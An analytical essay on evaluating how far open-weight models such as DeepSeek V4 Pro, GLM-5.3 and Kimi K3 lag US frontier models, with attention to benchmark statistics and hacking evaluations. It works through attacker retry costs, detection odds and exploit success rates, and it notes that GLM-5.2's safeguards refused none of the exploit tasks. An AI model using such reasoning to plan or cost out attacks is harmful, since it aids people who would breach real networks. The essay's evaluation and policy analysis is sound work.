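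Contamination, the leaking of test questions into training data, can also make a gap look small. *Laplace-PSN-IRT*, a 2026 paper on the uncertainty of such estimates, cites evidence that mainstream benchmarks are saturated and likely contaminated. Harder questions address saturation, but they must also be absent from the training data to address contamination.

V4 Pro's results do not show how much contamination contributed. Its wide gaps on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, both held out, are consistent with contamination. But it did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, whose exercises come from an existing hacking platform at Arizona State University. And it did well on the February 2026 competition, held only about two months before its release, which left little time for the questions to enter its training data. A real weakness in hacking, unfamiliar software work and abstract puzzles would explain the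 pattern about as well.

### Objections to the eight-month figure

Outsiders cannot inspect the questions in PortBench or ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set, so they have to trust that the tasks are sound and the scoring is fair. That trust is harder to give when a US government agency is assessing a Chinese company's model. CAISI ran V4 Pro on cloud machines it controlled, while the closed models ran on their developers' servers, so any leak of ARC-AGI questions through those servers would have favoured the closed models.

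CAISI could publish which tasks each model solved while keeping the tasks themselves private, since publishing them would destroy their value. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for releasing results at this level of detail. It shows how such data can help reveal whether a benchmark measures the intended ability or something else, such as a model's handling of the answer format. Outsiders could also use the data to refit CAISI's scale under their own assumptions.

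Keeping questions private doesn't remove every advantage of training for a test. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, point out that any task precise enough to score automatically is also precise enough to train on, and that training tasks may closely resemble private test tasks. They also note that benchmarks can understate ability, because testers run them on low budgets and average over many attempts. An attacker may need only one success and be willing to pay for many attempts. PortBench's 44% therefore measures typical performance within a budget of one million weighted tokens, and V4 Pro might do considerably better with more tokens.

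CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the tasks in CTF-Archive-Diamond and used item response theory to estimate its results on the rest. This is reasonable if the one-parameter model behind the estimate is right, but any error in that model would affect the 32% hacking score, and hacking makes up a fifth of the total weight.

The published percentages give a rough idea of how much this could matter.

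| Average of published scores | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five domains, weighted equally | 83% | 71% | 63% |
| Without hacking | 86% | 77% | 71% |
| Without hacking and abstract reasoning | 88% | 82% | 79% |
| Nine benchmarks, weighted equally | 87% | 77% | 72% |

Leaving out the hacking score narrows the gap between V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 from about eight points to six. Using an estimated hacking score is a weakness in the evaluation, but V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 with or without it.

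The choice of domains makes more difference. Without hacking and abstract reasoning, V4 Pro is only about two and a half points behind Opus 4.6, and the two-month figure starts to look plausible. CAISI weights each domain equally, so one set of visual puzzles counts as much as three mathematics competitions. Weighting each benchmark equally would be no more neutral, since mathematics would make up a third of the total just because CAISI included three competitions.

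Any overall score needs weights, and the right ones depend on its purpose. Someone choosing a model to help with science homework has no reason to give hacking a fifth of the weight, while someone worried about cyberattacks may want to count nothing else. CAISI at least fixed and published its weights. It later applied the same approach to hacking tasks alone when it assessed Kimi K3 with AISI, so it didn't have to weigh hacking against mathematics.

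The one-parameter model places all systems on a single scale, which assumes that a more capable system has better odds on every task. Opus 4.6 scored 199 points more than V4 Pro, so the model predicts that it had about three times V4 Pro's odds of success on every task. But V4 Pro did slightly better on all three mathematics competitions and on FrontierScience. Each difference is small enough to be chance, but together they suggest that V4 Pro is stronger in mathematics and science, relative to Opus 4.6, than on the tasks where it fell behind.

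*LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) instead proposes a statistical model that gives each AI system a separate capability score, θ, for each domain. V4 Pro would then have five scores and five lags, which would be more informative but harder to summarize.

The assumption that all tasks separate models equally sharply is also doubtful. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested it on eight safety benchmarks with up to 192 models, and it failed on all eight. Within each benchmark, the tasks' slopes, which measure how sharply they separate models, varied roughly tenfold. A single factor explained only 47% of the variation between models, while three factors explained 77%.

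These results apply only partly to CAISI's evaluation, because capability tests mostly measure the same thing, which is whether answers are correct. Some of the safety benchmarks score models on refusing harmful requests, while another scores them on answering harmless requests that look harmful. A cautious model tends to do well on the first kind and badly on the second, so a single scale was likely to fit these benchmarks poorly.

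Unequal slopes would still change the worked example. If V4 Pro has an even chance on a task, GPT-5.5's chance is 93% when the task has the average slope, 79% when it has half that slope, and 99.5% when it has twice that slope. The factor of 14 is best understood as a typical value across the suite, and it is a poor guide to any particular task.

Item response theory comes from human testing, where thousands of people may sit the same exam. AI benchmarks have many more questions and far fewer test-takers. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, July 2026) examined whether the theory suits them. The study simulated results under 18,000 conditions, using question properties and capability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, and compared four methods of fitting item response models. The classical methods were sometimes too slow or impossible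 to run on large benchmarks. The faster methods could give unreliable rankings when there were few AI models or when their capabilities were clustered or skewed.

CAISI had 35 models, and models from the same period tend to cluster, so the warning is relevant. The ranking of GPT-5.5 above V4 Pro is still reliable, because GPT-5.5 scored at least as high on all nine published benchmarks, but the size of the gap between them depends on the statistical model.

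Another argument for CAISI's simple formula is that, with only 35 models, estimates of thousands of slopes would probably be very noisy. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted slopes separately on two halves of their models, the 25 tasks with the steepest slopes in one half kept only 28% of that steepness in the other half on one benchmark, and 38% on another. Adding statistical constraints raised these figures to 68% and 76%. Leaving the slopes out introduces a known error but makes the estimates more stable.

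*Position* (2025) makes the broader criticism that item response theory is itself a theory of what capability is. When tasks have different slopes, two models with the same percentage of correct answers can get different capability estimates. CAISI's version avoids this, but it still defines capability as whatever best predicts success across its chosen tasks. Plain percentages involve a choice too, since averaging them treats a gain from 50% to 52% as equal to one from 98% to 100%. In a report for CAISI's parent agency, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) argue that an explicit statistical model gives better estimates of uncertainty and question difficulty.

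The objections cast more doubt on the figure of eight months than on the claim that V4 Pro was well behind on some important tasks. CAISI's estimate is better evidence of the gap in general capability than a lag inferred from DeepSeek's results, because CAISI's test suite was broader, fixed in advance and partly held out. Costa praises this design, along with CAISI's fixed token budgets and cost reporting. But eight months is an average over very different gaps. In mathematics V4 Pro roughly matched a model two or three months old, and in hacking it scored the same as GPT-5.4 mini, a small and cheap model.

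### Gaps that shrink on one measure and grow on another

The three-task example can also describe one test over time. Suppose the successors to V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both improve but stay 460 points apart. When the test is new, the trailing model solves 1% of the tasks and the gap is 11.5 percentage points. The gap grows to 43 percentage points, then shrinks to two as the test becomes saturated. Someone following only this test would report that the trailing developer had fallen behind and then caught up, although the latent gap never changed.

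Fogelson and colleagues examine this problem in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, presented at a workshop in July 2026. They prove that gaps on measures with an upper limit eventually vanish, and show that many of these measures are closely related to one without a limit. A chess player's chance of beating a given opponent cannot exceed 100%, but the Elo rating calculated from such chances can keep rising. The gap between chess programs still matters when they play each other, but not to someone who only wants to beat a human, since even a cheap smartphone can beat the world champion.

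Percentages and CAISI's latent scores are related in the same way, as are error rates and time horizons. If a model fails each step of a task with probability ε, the longest task it completes half the time has about 0.69/ε steps. That is about 69 steps for a model that fails 1% of steps and 693 for one that fails 0.1%. Their success rates on a single step differ by less than one percentage point, but their time horizons differ by a factor of ten.

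Fogelson and colleagues also work out when the gap between two developers closes on a measure with no upper limit. If the developers' computing power C grows exponentially at different rates, the difference in log C grows forever, but the difference in log(log C) approaches a constant. For well-behaved measures, the gap therefore vanishes only if the measure grows more slowly than log(log C), which itself grows extremely slowly. Some evidence suggests that latent capability rises in proportion to log C, in which case the gap would keep widening.

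They project METR's time horizons for two developers who both start level with GPT-4 in March 2023. Both benefit from better hardware and algorithms, but only one keeps raising its spending, and the other progresses at about 55% of the leader's speed. Their published formula implies that the gap in success rates on tasks that take a person an hour is about 34 percentage points after three and a half years and less than three points after ten. By then the leader's time horizon is about 210 times as long as the follower's. These are stylised estimates rather than forecasts, but they show that the same trend can narrow the gap in success rates while widening the gap in time horizons.

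The policy implications differ just as much. If the danger lies in crossing a fixed threshold, such as reliably guiding a novice through a hazardous procedure, restricting a rival's access to computer chips only delays when the rival crosses it. If the advantage goes to whoever can do the longest or hardest tasks, the same restrictions can preserve a lead for as long as the difference in computing power keeps growing. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that analysts should decide which measure reflects what they value before asking whether a gap is closing. This is sound advice, but people often choose the measure with the most data.

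### The 2.7% gap between the United States and China

Two weeks before CAISI's evaluation, news reports gave a very different impression. The Next Web (2026) reported that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models had collapsed to 2.7%, compared with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points on major benchmarks in 2023. Readers could easily have taken 2.7% to mean that the best Chinese model solved 2.7% fewer tasks.

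The figure comes from the technical performance chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) and is based on ratings from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the one they prefer. Arena turns the votes into ratings similar to Elo ratings. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was rated 1,503, and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, was rated 1,464. The difference is 39 points, or 2.7% of 1,464. Fortune (2026) reported both numbers.

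A percentage gap between Elo ratings has no useful meaning because the zero of the scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, each model would win as many votes as before, but the gap would fall from 2.7% to 1.6%. The same arithmetic on CAISI's scale would put GPT-5.5 an equally meaningless 58% ahead of V4 Pro. The percentage can also depend on which rating is the divisor. Stanford HAI gives the 49-point gap between the best closed and open-weight models as 3.3% in one place and 3.4% in another.

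By the usual Elo formula, a 39-point lead implies that voters would prefer Claude Opus 4.6 about 56% of the time. In May 2023 the leading US model was more than 300 points ahead, which implies at least 85%. The gap in voters' preferences had therefore narrowed a great deal. The mistake is in the percentage gap and in comparing it with benchmark scores.

A model can nearly tie on Arena and still show a long lag on CAISI's tests. Many Arena users ask questions that any leading model answers well, so their votes depend on style and tone. Few can judge whether a model could break into a computer system or rewrite a large program correctly. Stanford HAI also cites research suggesting that developers can improve their ratings by training on Arena data, or by testing several versions of a model before listing one publicly. The 2.7% figure is therefore weak evidence about capability on difficult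 tasks, and it does not measure how many months separate the two countries.

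## GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 on hacking tasks

How far open-weight models lag behind the frontier at hacking depends heavily on the test. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short exercises and almost seven months behind on a long simulated attack. Kimi K3, released a month later, completed that attack in one of ten runs. On a different test, Kimi K3 never reached the final and most dangerous stage, which leading US models reached about half the time.

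### Short tasks and a long attack

In its July 2026 study, AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks, each testing a few specific skills. A technical person with little security experience could do 18 of them, while 25 need about one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten, and eight need more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it.

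GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the February models at all four levels of difficulty. Comparing each level matters because a model could reach the same average by doing better on easy tasks and failing the expert ones. The comparison on expert tasks is rough because there were only eight of them.

AISI's longer test, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and works through a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model for hacking. V4 Pro lagged by at least seven months on this test, so AISI's headline range of four to seven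 months fits GLM-5.2 better.

AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The evidence that the lag has narrowed comes mainly from the short tasks, since a lag of almost seven months is still within the 2025 range.

AISI gives the network result less weight because it has only a few such networks, compared with 70 short tasks. It also can't tell why a model stalls. The model may lack the hacking skill for one step, or it may be unable to follow a long plan. The difference matters for misuse because a skilled attacker could get a model past one hard step, but would have to supervise a model that keeps losing track of its plan.

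The number of steps completed is also an uneven measure of progress. As TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* explains, later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge. A model that reaches step 16 has therefore done less than half the work.

The short tasks are better for following the trend because there are more of them, so one odd task matters less. But the network test is closer to a real attack, so it is more relevant to what a model could do on its own against a poorly defended company. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, takes the wider gap on the network test as a sign that open models can look strong but generalise less well than closed ones. That is plausible, but two models on a few networks are weak evidence for it.

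In CAISI's assessment, GLM-5.2's lag on hacking was two months shorter than its lag overall, so testing the dangerous task does not always give a longer lag. Hacking also involves more than one ability, and the leading model differed between two tests. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, the set of hacking exercises, GPT-5.5 scored 71%, Anthropic's Mythos Preview 66% and GLM-5.2 39%. On ExploitBench, which tests turning known software flaws into working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57%, GPT-5.5 41% and GLM-5.2 21%.

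### How an average can hide the last step

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests models on 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable version and the fix for the flaw, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. A program then checks up to 16 milestones, from reaching the flawed code to full code execution, which means running code of the attacker's choice on the target. CAISI's score is the percentage of milestones reached across all the flaws.

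*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench and The Last Ones. The exact ExploitBench percentages below come from Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, average score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
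| ExploitBench, full code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| The Last Ones, average step reached | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| The Last Ones, complete attacks | none reported | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never achieved full code execution, although its average score was about 42% of the leaders' average. The ratio of averages may therefore overstate how dangerous it was relative to the leaders.

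Two models with the same average score can differ widely in how often they take control of the target. Suppose one model reaches eight of the 16 milestones on every flaw, and another reaches all 16 on half the flaws and none on the rest. Both score 50%, but only the second ever takes control, and it does so on half the flaws.

The easy milestones also raise the scores of weak models. When Lee and Brumley tested nine models, every one reached the flawed code for at least 38 of the 41 flaws, largely because the fix reveals where the flaw is. Two of the 16 milestones require only reaching that code, so nearly every model gets about 12 points from them. Those points could make up half of GLM-5.2's score.

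The last step may determine the risk because an attacker who can only crash a program can disrupt it, while one who can run code may be able to steal data or take over the machine. The number of completed attacks is therefore the better measure for someone who depends entirely on the model. A skilled attacker can finish a partial attack by hand, so the average is more informative about how the model helps them, although it doesn't measure how much time the model saves.

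On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 looks less capable if judged by its average number of steps than by its one completed run. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never completed the attack, while Mythos Preview averaged 22 and completed it in three of ten runs. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and completed the attack in one of ten runs. That run took 32 steps, so the other nine averaged about 15, slightly fewer than Opus 4.6.

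The lag also depends on which earlier model it is measured from. Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April, was the first model to complete The Last Ones, and Kimi K3 came out 100 days later. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations, so a comparison with publicly available models could start instead from GPT-5.5, which also completed the attack and came out 84 days before Kimi K3. Both lags are shorter than the four months AISI measured for GLM-5.2 on the short tasks.

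Kimi K3 has not reached the threshold for full code execution, so we can say only that its lag on this measure was at least 100 days at its release. In Lee and Brumley's main test, Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 18 of the 41 flaws, while none of the eight publicly available models achieved it on any. GPT-5.5 achieved it on one flaw when it ran in OpenAI's own coding software.

The security company Irregular found a similar pattern in a separate evaluation, *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model in Irregular's tests to solve a challenge in a suite of multi-stage attacks. GLM-5.2 had often completed the early stages but never a whole challenge. On a harder suite, in which models look for flaws in real software, Kimi K3 made progress but solved none of the challenges. Irregular concluded that open-weight models are held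 back less by gaps in basic security knowledge than by difficulty sustaining long operations and turning partial progress into finished attacks.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers a different explanation for the weak hacking scores. The US government's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Claude Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would contain little about hacking. This would explain why Kimi K3 did better on general tests than on hacking tests. But the explanation depends on the allegation, which the hacking scores cannot confirm, because too little training on long attacks would produce much the same scores.

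### What retries cost

If each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, an attacker's chance of at least one success in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 90% chance of at least one success, a model that succeeds in a fraction p of runs needs at least ln(0.1) / ln(1 − p) runs. That is 22 runs for Kimi K3, at its observed success rate of 10%, and two for the best US model, at 70%. Kimi K3 therefore needs 11 times as many runs, although the US model is seven times as likely to succeed in a single run.

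Those extra runs are cheap. According to AISI, a run that used the full 100 million tokens cost about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for V4 Pro. AISI gave no price for Kimi K3, but at GLM-5.2's price, 22 full runs would cost $1,012, or about $50 for each of the 20 hours a human expert would need. Two runs of a stronger model at $85 each would cost $170.

An attacker who stopped after the first success would usually pay less. With a limit of 22 runs, the weaker model would need about nine runs on average, costing around $415. With a limit of two, the stronger model would need an average of 1.3 runs, costing about $110. Both costs are still upper estimates, because a successful run may end before it uses all its tokens. At these prices, cost would not stop many attackers from using the weaker model.

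A low price doesn't help if the model cannot do the task. In Lee and Brumley's test, a run cost about $5 on average with Kimi K2.6 and $204 with Mythos Preview, but Kimi K2.6 did not get much further than crashing the program. Weaker models often stalled with much of their budget unused, so Lee and Brumley suspect that reasoning limited these models, not budget. If so, repeating the same run many times would achieve little.

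Detection can also make retries useless. Suppose that each failed run carries a probability d of alerting a defender, who then shuts the attacker out for good. Even with unlimited money, the attacker's chance of eventually succeeding is

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

If d is 20%, this is 36% for the model that succeeds in 10% of runs and 92% for the one that succeeds in 70%. To reach 90%, the weaker model needs d to be below about 1.2%, while the stronger one needs it to be below about 26%. Retrying is much less effective at closing the reliability gap when the target is watchful. Being shut out of one target matters less to an attacker who doesn't care which company they breach, because they can try many targets once each.

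The calculation also assumes that failures are independent. Suppose the model never succeeds on half of networks and succeeds 20% of the time on the other half, for an average of 10%. With 22 tries against a randomly chosen network, the attacker has only about a 50% chance of success. Further tries barely help, because on the impossible networks the model keeps failing for the same reason. The ten runs on The Last Ones all used the same network, so they can't show how often a network is impossible for the model.

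*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares spending a fixed number of tokens on one long attempt with splitting them across ten shorter ones. Splitting them raised success from 50% to 78% on medical questions, but only from 67% to 70% on software repairs, which take many steps in a persistent environment. A simulated attack is more like the software repairs. But each of the ten attempts had only a tenth of the tokens, whereas the 22 runs in the example all have a full budget. The study therefore shows that retries help less on some kinds of task, but not how much less they help on network attacks.

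Later attempts can also build on earlier ones. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that, in its own tests, a model used the progress a different model had made earlier, which saved time and money. If a company does not fully clean up after a failed attack, the next attempt may start further along, and an attacker may need fewer than 22 attempts.

### What ten runs can show

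The success rates are uncertain because each comes from only ten runs. The 95% intervals below are exact binomial intervals, which again assume that the runs are independent.

| Complete attacks | Plausible success rate | Runs needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% | 4 to about 900 |
| 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% | 2 to 8 |
| 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% | 1 to 6 |

Kimi K3 might therefore need anywhere from four tries to several hundred. The figure of 22 in the example assumes that its true success rate is the observed 10%. The evidence that the models differ is stronger. If two models were equally reliable, chance would produce a difference as large as one success against seven only about 2% of the time, and a difference as large as one against six about 6% of the time.

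Smaller differences mean very little. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten runs and Mythos Preview in three. A later AISI report, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, gave three of ten for GPT-5.5 and six of ten for a newer version of Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview's rise from three to six could easily be chance. The newer version also completed a second simulated network, which no model had done before, and this is better evidence that it was stronger.

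The gap in full code execution on ExploitBench is better established than the gap in complete network attacks, although it was measured on only one piece of software. If the 41 flaws were independent trials, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of at most about 9%, while the leading models succeeded on 49%.

### Test conditions that change the gap

The Last Ones has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately built path to the end. Completing it is evidence that a model can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access. A defended network would lower every model's success rate and might widen the gap between models, since a weaker model that makes more failed attempts gives defenders more chances to notice it. It could also stop all current models, leaving no gap. AISI plans to add active defences to its tests. Without them, The Last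 Ones may soon be saturated.

Token limits can make the gap look too small. McFadyen and colleagues found that three of five models were still improving on The Last Ones when they reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and that newer models generally make better use of large budgets. The short tasks have a much tighter limit of 2.5 million tokens. But when AISI raised it to 50 million and used its full set of 96 tasks, the open models still matched the same closed models, so the tight limit probably doesn't explain the four-month lag.

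Lee and Brumley's results suggest how much it could matter that AISI did no tuning for open models. They added automatic reminders telling a model to keep going or submit its work. With the reminders, GPT-5.5 got beyond a crash on 22 flaws, up from 13, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on 8, down from 16. CAISI also used reminders when it tested GLM-5.2, so its results partly reflect how well each model responds to them.

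GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% (±0.9) on ExploitBench in CAISI's July assessment and 24.4% in the joint assessment two weeks later. The three-point difference is large compared with the stated margin, so a change in set-up or scoring is a more likely cause than chance alone. For example, the two assessments may have combined repeated runs differently. Lee and Brumley's main results count a milestone if any of three runs reaches it, whereas Epoch AI's published scores average over runs, which gives a lower number for any model with inconsistent results.

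Kimi K3 leads GLM-5.2 by 7.8 points in the joint assessment, but using GLM-5.2's score from the earlier report would make the lead 10.8 points. That three-point difference is small compared with the 44-point gap between Kimi K3 and the leading US models, but not compared with Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2. Analysts should not subtract scores from different reports, even when the benchmark has the same name.

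The joint assessment also describes its Kimi K3 results as preliminary. The hosting set-up allowed only some tests to be run. Kimi K3's position on CAISI's hacking scale comes from ExploitBench alone, so it has a wider margin of error than the other models' positions.

Finally, the results for the US models don't reflect the system-level safeguards that public users face. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests, but it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI used to check its safeguards. An attacker without special access to a closed model may therefore find a weaker open-weight model more useful.

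## GLM-5.3 and the head start for defenders

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted it to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published the weights about two weeks later. The selected organisations therefore had roughly 143 days before the weights were public. How much that time helped depends on how long repairs take and on how close GLM-5.3 came to Mythos Preview, which testers disagree about.

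### The jump in April

According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the members of Anthropic's programme, Project Glasswing, included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic gave them $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software.

Anthropic was most concerned about exploits, which are attacks that use a flaw in software. In an Anthropic experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had several hundred attempts to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits and succeeded twice. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in the same experiment. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives this ability as one of the main reasons for the restricted release.

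Outside evidence supports the claim of a jump. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index, the Cyber ECI. Mythos Preview reached its score on that index about seven months earlier than a straight line through the leading scores since early 2025 would predict (90% interval: 3 to 13 months). The size of the jump is therefore uncertain, but there is little doubt that it happened. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the same trend. Some sceptics had thought the two models equal, partly because they relied on tests of an earlier version of Mythos Preview or on benchmarks that both models had nearly saturated.

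The index mostly measures exploitation. The evidence that Mythos Preview was also much better at finding flaws is weaker. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but spending on the search for flaws had also risen sharply. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked open-source program, and raised four false alarms. Epoch concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages were raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws were serious.

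This affects when the head start began. Attackers and defenders both have to find a flaw before they can exploit or repair it. Defenders who started searching with older models had some of the capability they needed before April, even though the ability that alarmed Anthropic was new.

### From GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 in two months

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 only 59 days after it released GLM-5.2. The company's page for the model, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every improvement to post-training, since both models use the same base model. Developers first train a base model on a huge amount of text, which is slow and expensive, then use post-training to improve it at particular kinds of work. In one common method, the model attempts a task, a program checks the result, and the developer adjusts the model's parameters to make whatever led to success more likely.

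Hacking and programming suit this method because a program can often check whether an attempt worked. According to SiliconANGLE, Z.ai scaled the method up by having AI agents build practice environments modelled on real software projects and write exercises for them. Some exercises took days to complete. Another agent checked that each exercise had a solution before GLM-5.3 tried it.

Z.ai's own results show where the extra training helped most.

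| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Best closed model in Z.ai's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench, average score | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, two hours per task | 29 of 869 | 105 of 869 | 216 of 869 |
| ExploitGym, six hours per task | 39 of 869 | 130 of 869 | 293 of 869 |

In CyberGym, a model tries to crash a program using a description of a known flaw. The other two benchmarks give credit for going beyond a crash, up to full code execution. GLM-5.3's score rose by about a tenth on CyberGym, but its ExploitGym count more than tripled.

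A small gain in reliability can have this effect when a task has many steps. A model that gets each of ten steps right 80% of the time completes the whole task 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). If the rate per step rises to 90%, it completes the task 35% of the time. These rates are only illustrative, since nobody has published GLM-5.3's success rate per step, but they show how two months of training could triple one score and barely change another.

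Japan's AI Safety Institute also found a large improvement. In results published on 30 October, it rated GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploits at more than twice that of its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

Accounts differ on whether Z.ai intended the model's hacking ability. On its model page, Z.ai calls the ability "emergent" and says it developed faster than the company expected. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai specifically trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Both accounts can be true, since Z.ai may have trained for the skill and got more of it than it planned. Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview on security tasks, which suggests other developers could get similar abilities from general training in programming.

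The unchanged base model also matters for decisions about releasing weights. GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, so a group with enough computing power and suitable exercises could, in principle, have trained it towards GLM-5.3's capabilities. Testing GLM-5.2 as released would not have revealed this, because its ExploitBench score of 24% didn't measure how much two more months of training could improve it.

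### Level with the leaders or seven months behind

GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher on CyberGym than Claude Fable 5 (83.8%), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (83.6%) and an updated DeepSeek V4 Pro (83.3%). But its lead over Fable 5 is about ten tasks out of 1,507 in a single run, which could easily be due to chance. Epoch estimates that about 5% of the task descriptions are too vague to identify the right flaw, and suspects that the benchmark is essentially saturated.

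Z.ai also labels Fable 5's scores "with fallback". Fable 5 passes some sensitive requests to a weaker model, so its CyberGym score may partly reflect its safeguards. In Z.ai's results on the two harder benchmarks, the best closed model was clearly ahead of GLM-5.3. It scored almost 24 points higher on ExploitBench and solved more than twice as many tasks on ExploitGym.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, a model more than four months old by then. GLM-5.3 produced 50 working exploits in 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 56. If Mythos Preview also had 410 attempts, the success rates were 12% and 14%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This supports the claim that GLM-5.3 had roughly caught up with Mythos Preview on this test, but it doesn't show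 that GLM-5.3 had caught up with the frontier, which had since advanced.

Epoch's index gives the widest gap. Mantell and Stewart list GLM-5.3 at 160. GPT-5.4, from March, scored 157, and two models from April, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, scored 162 and 165. The closed frontier was at 171 in October. Mantell and Stewart conclude that the best open-weight model was about six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Barry reaches the same conclusion in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

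Much of this lag built up after GLM-5.3 came out. Mythos Preview was the first of the models that Mantell and Stewart list to score at least 160. It did so 143 days (4.7 months) before 28 August, about when Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, and 199 days (6.5 months) before 23 October. Epoch and Anthropic therefore disagree less than their headlines suggest. Epoch still scores GLM-5.3 five points below Mythos Preview, but it warns that some scores on the index come from only a few tests.

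Fasano and colleagues report that CAISI's 17 September assessment called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. That ranking is relevant to marginal risk, but it doesn't measure the capability gap between GLM-5.3 and closed models.

Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could carry out attacks with many dependent stages. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3, was the first closed model to show this kind of progress. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) notes that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

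Irregular's result of three out of 13 scenarios, or 23%, isn't directly comparable with the 29.2% that Mythos Preview scored on the same company's benchmark, so the small difference between them doesn't show a narrow capability gap. The 23% counts a scenario as complete if any run succeeded, while the 29.2% is the share of all runs that succeeded. A model that had ten tries at each scenario and completed three scenarios once each would have a success rate of only 2.3% by the second measure.

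Irregular also examined how GLM-5.3 got its answers. In one set of tests, the researchers planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. Memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs they examined. A model that remembers the original program can more easily spot the change, but that memory doesn't help it find a flaw that was always there. Using memorised code broke no rule in those tests, and Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so it may inflate scores without much changing the gap between GLM-5.3 and those models.

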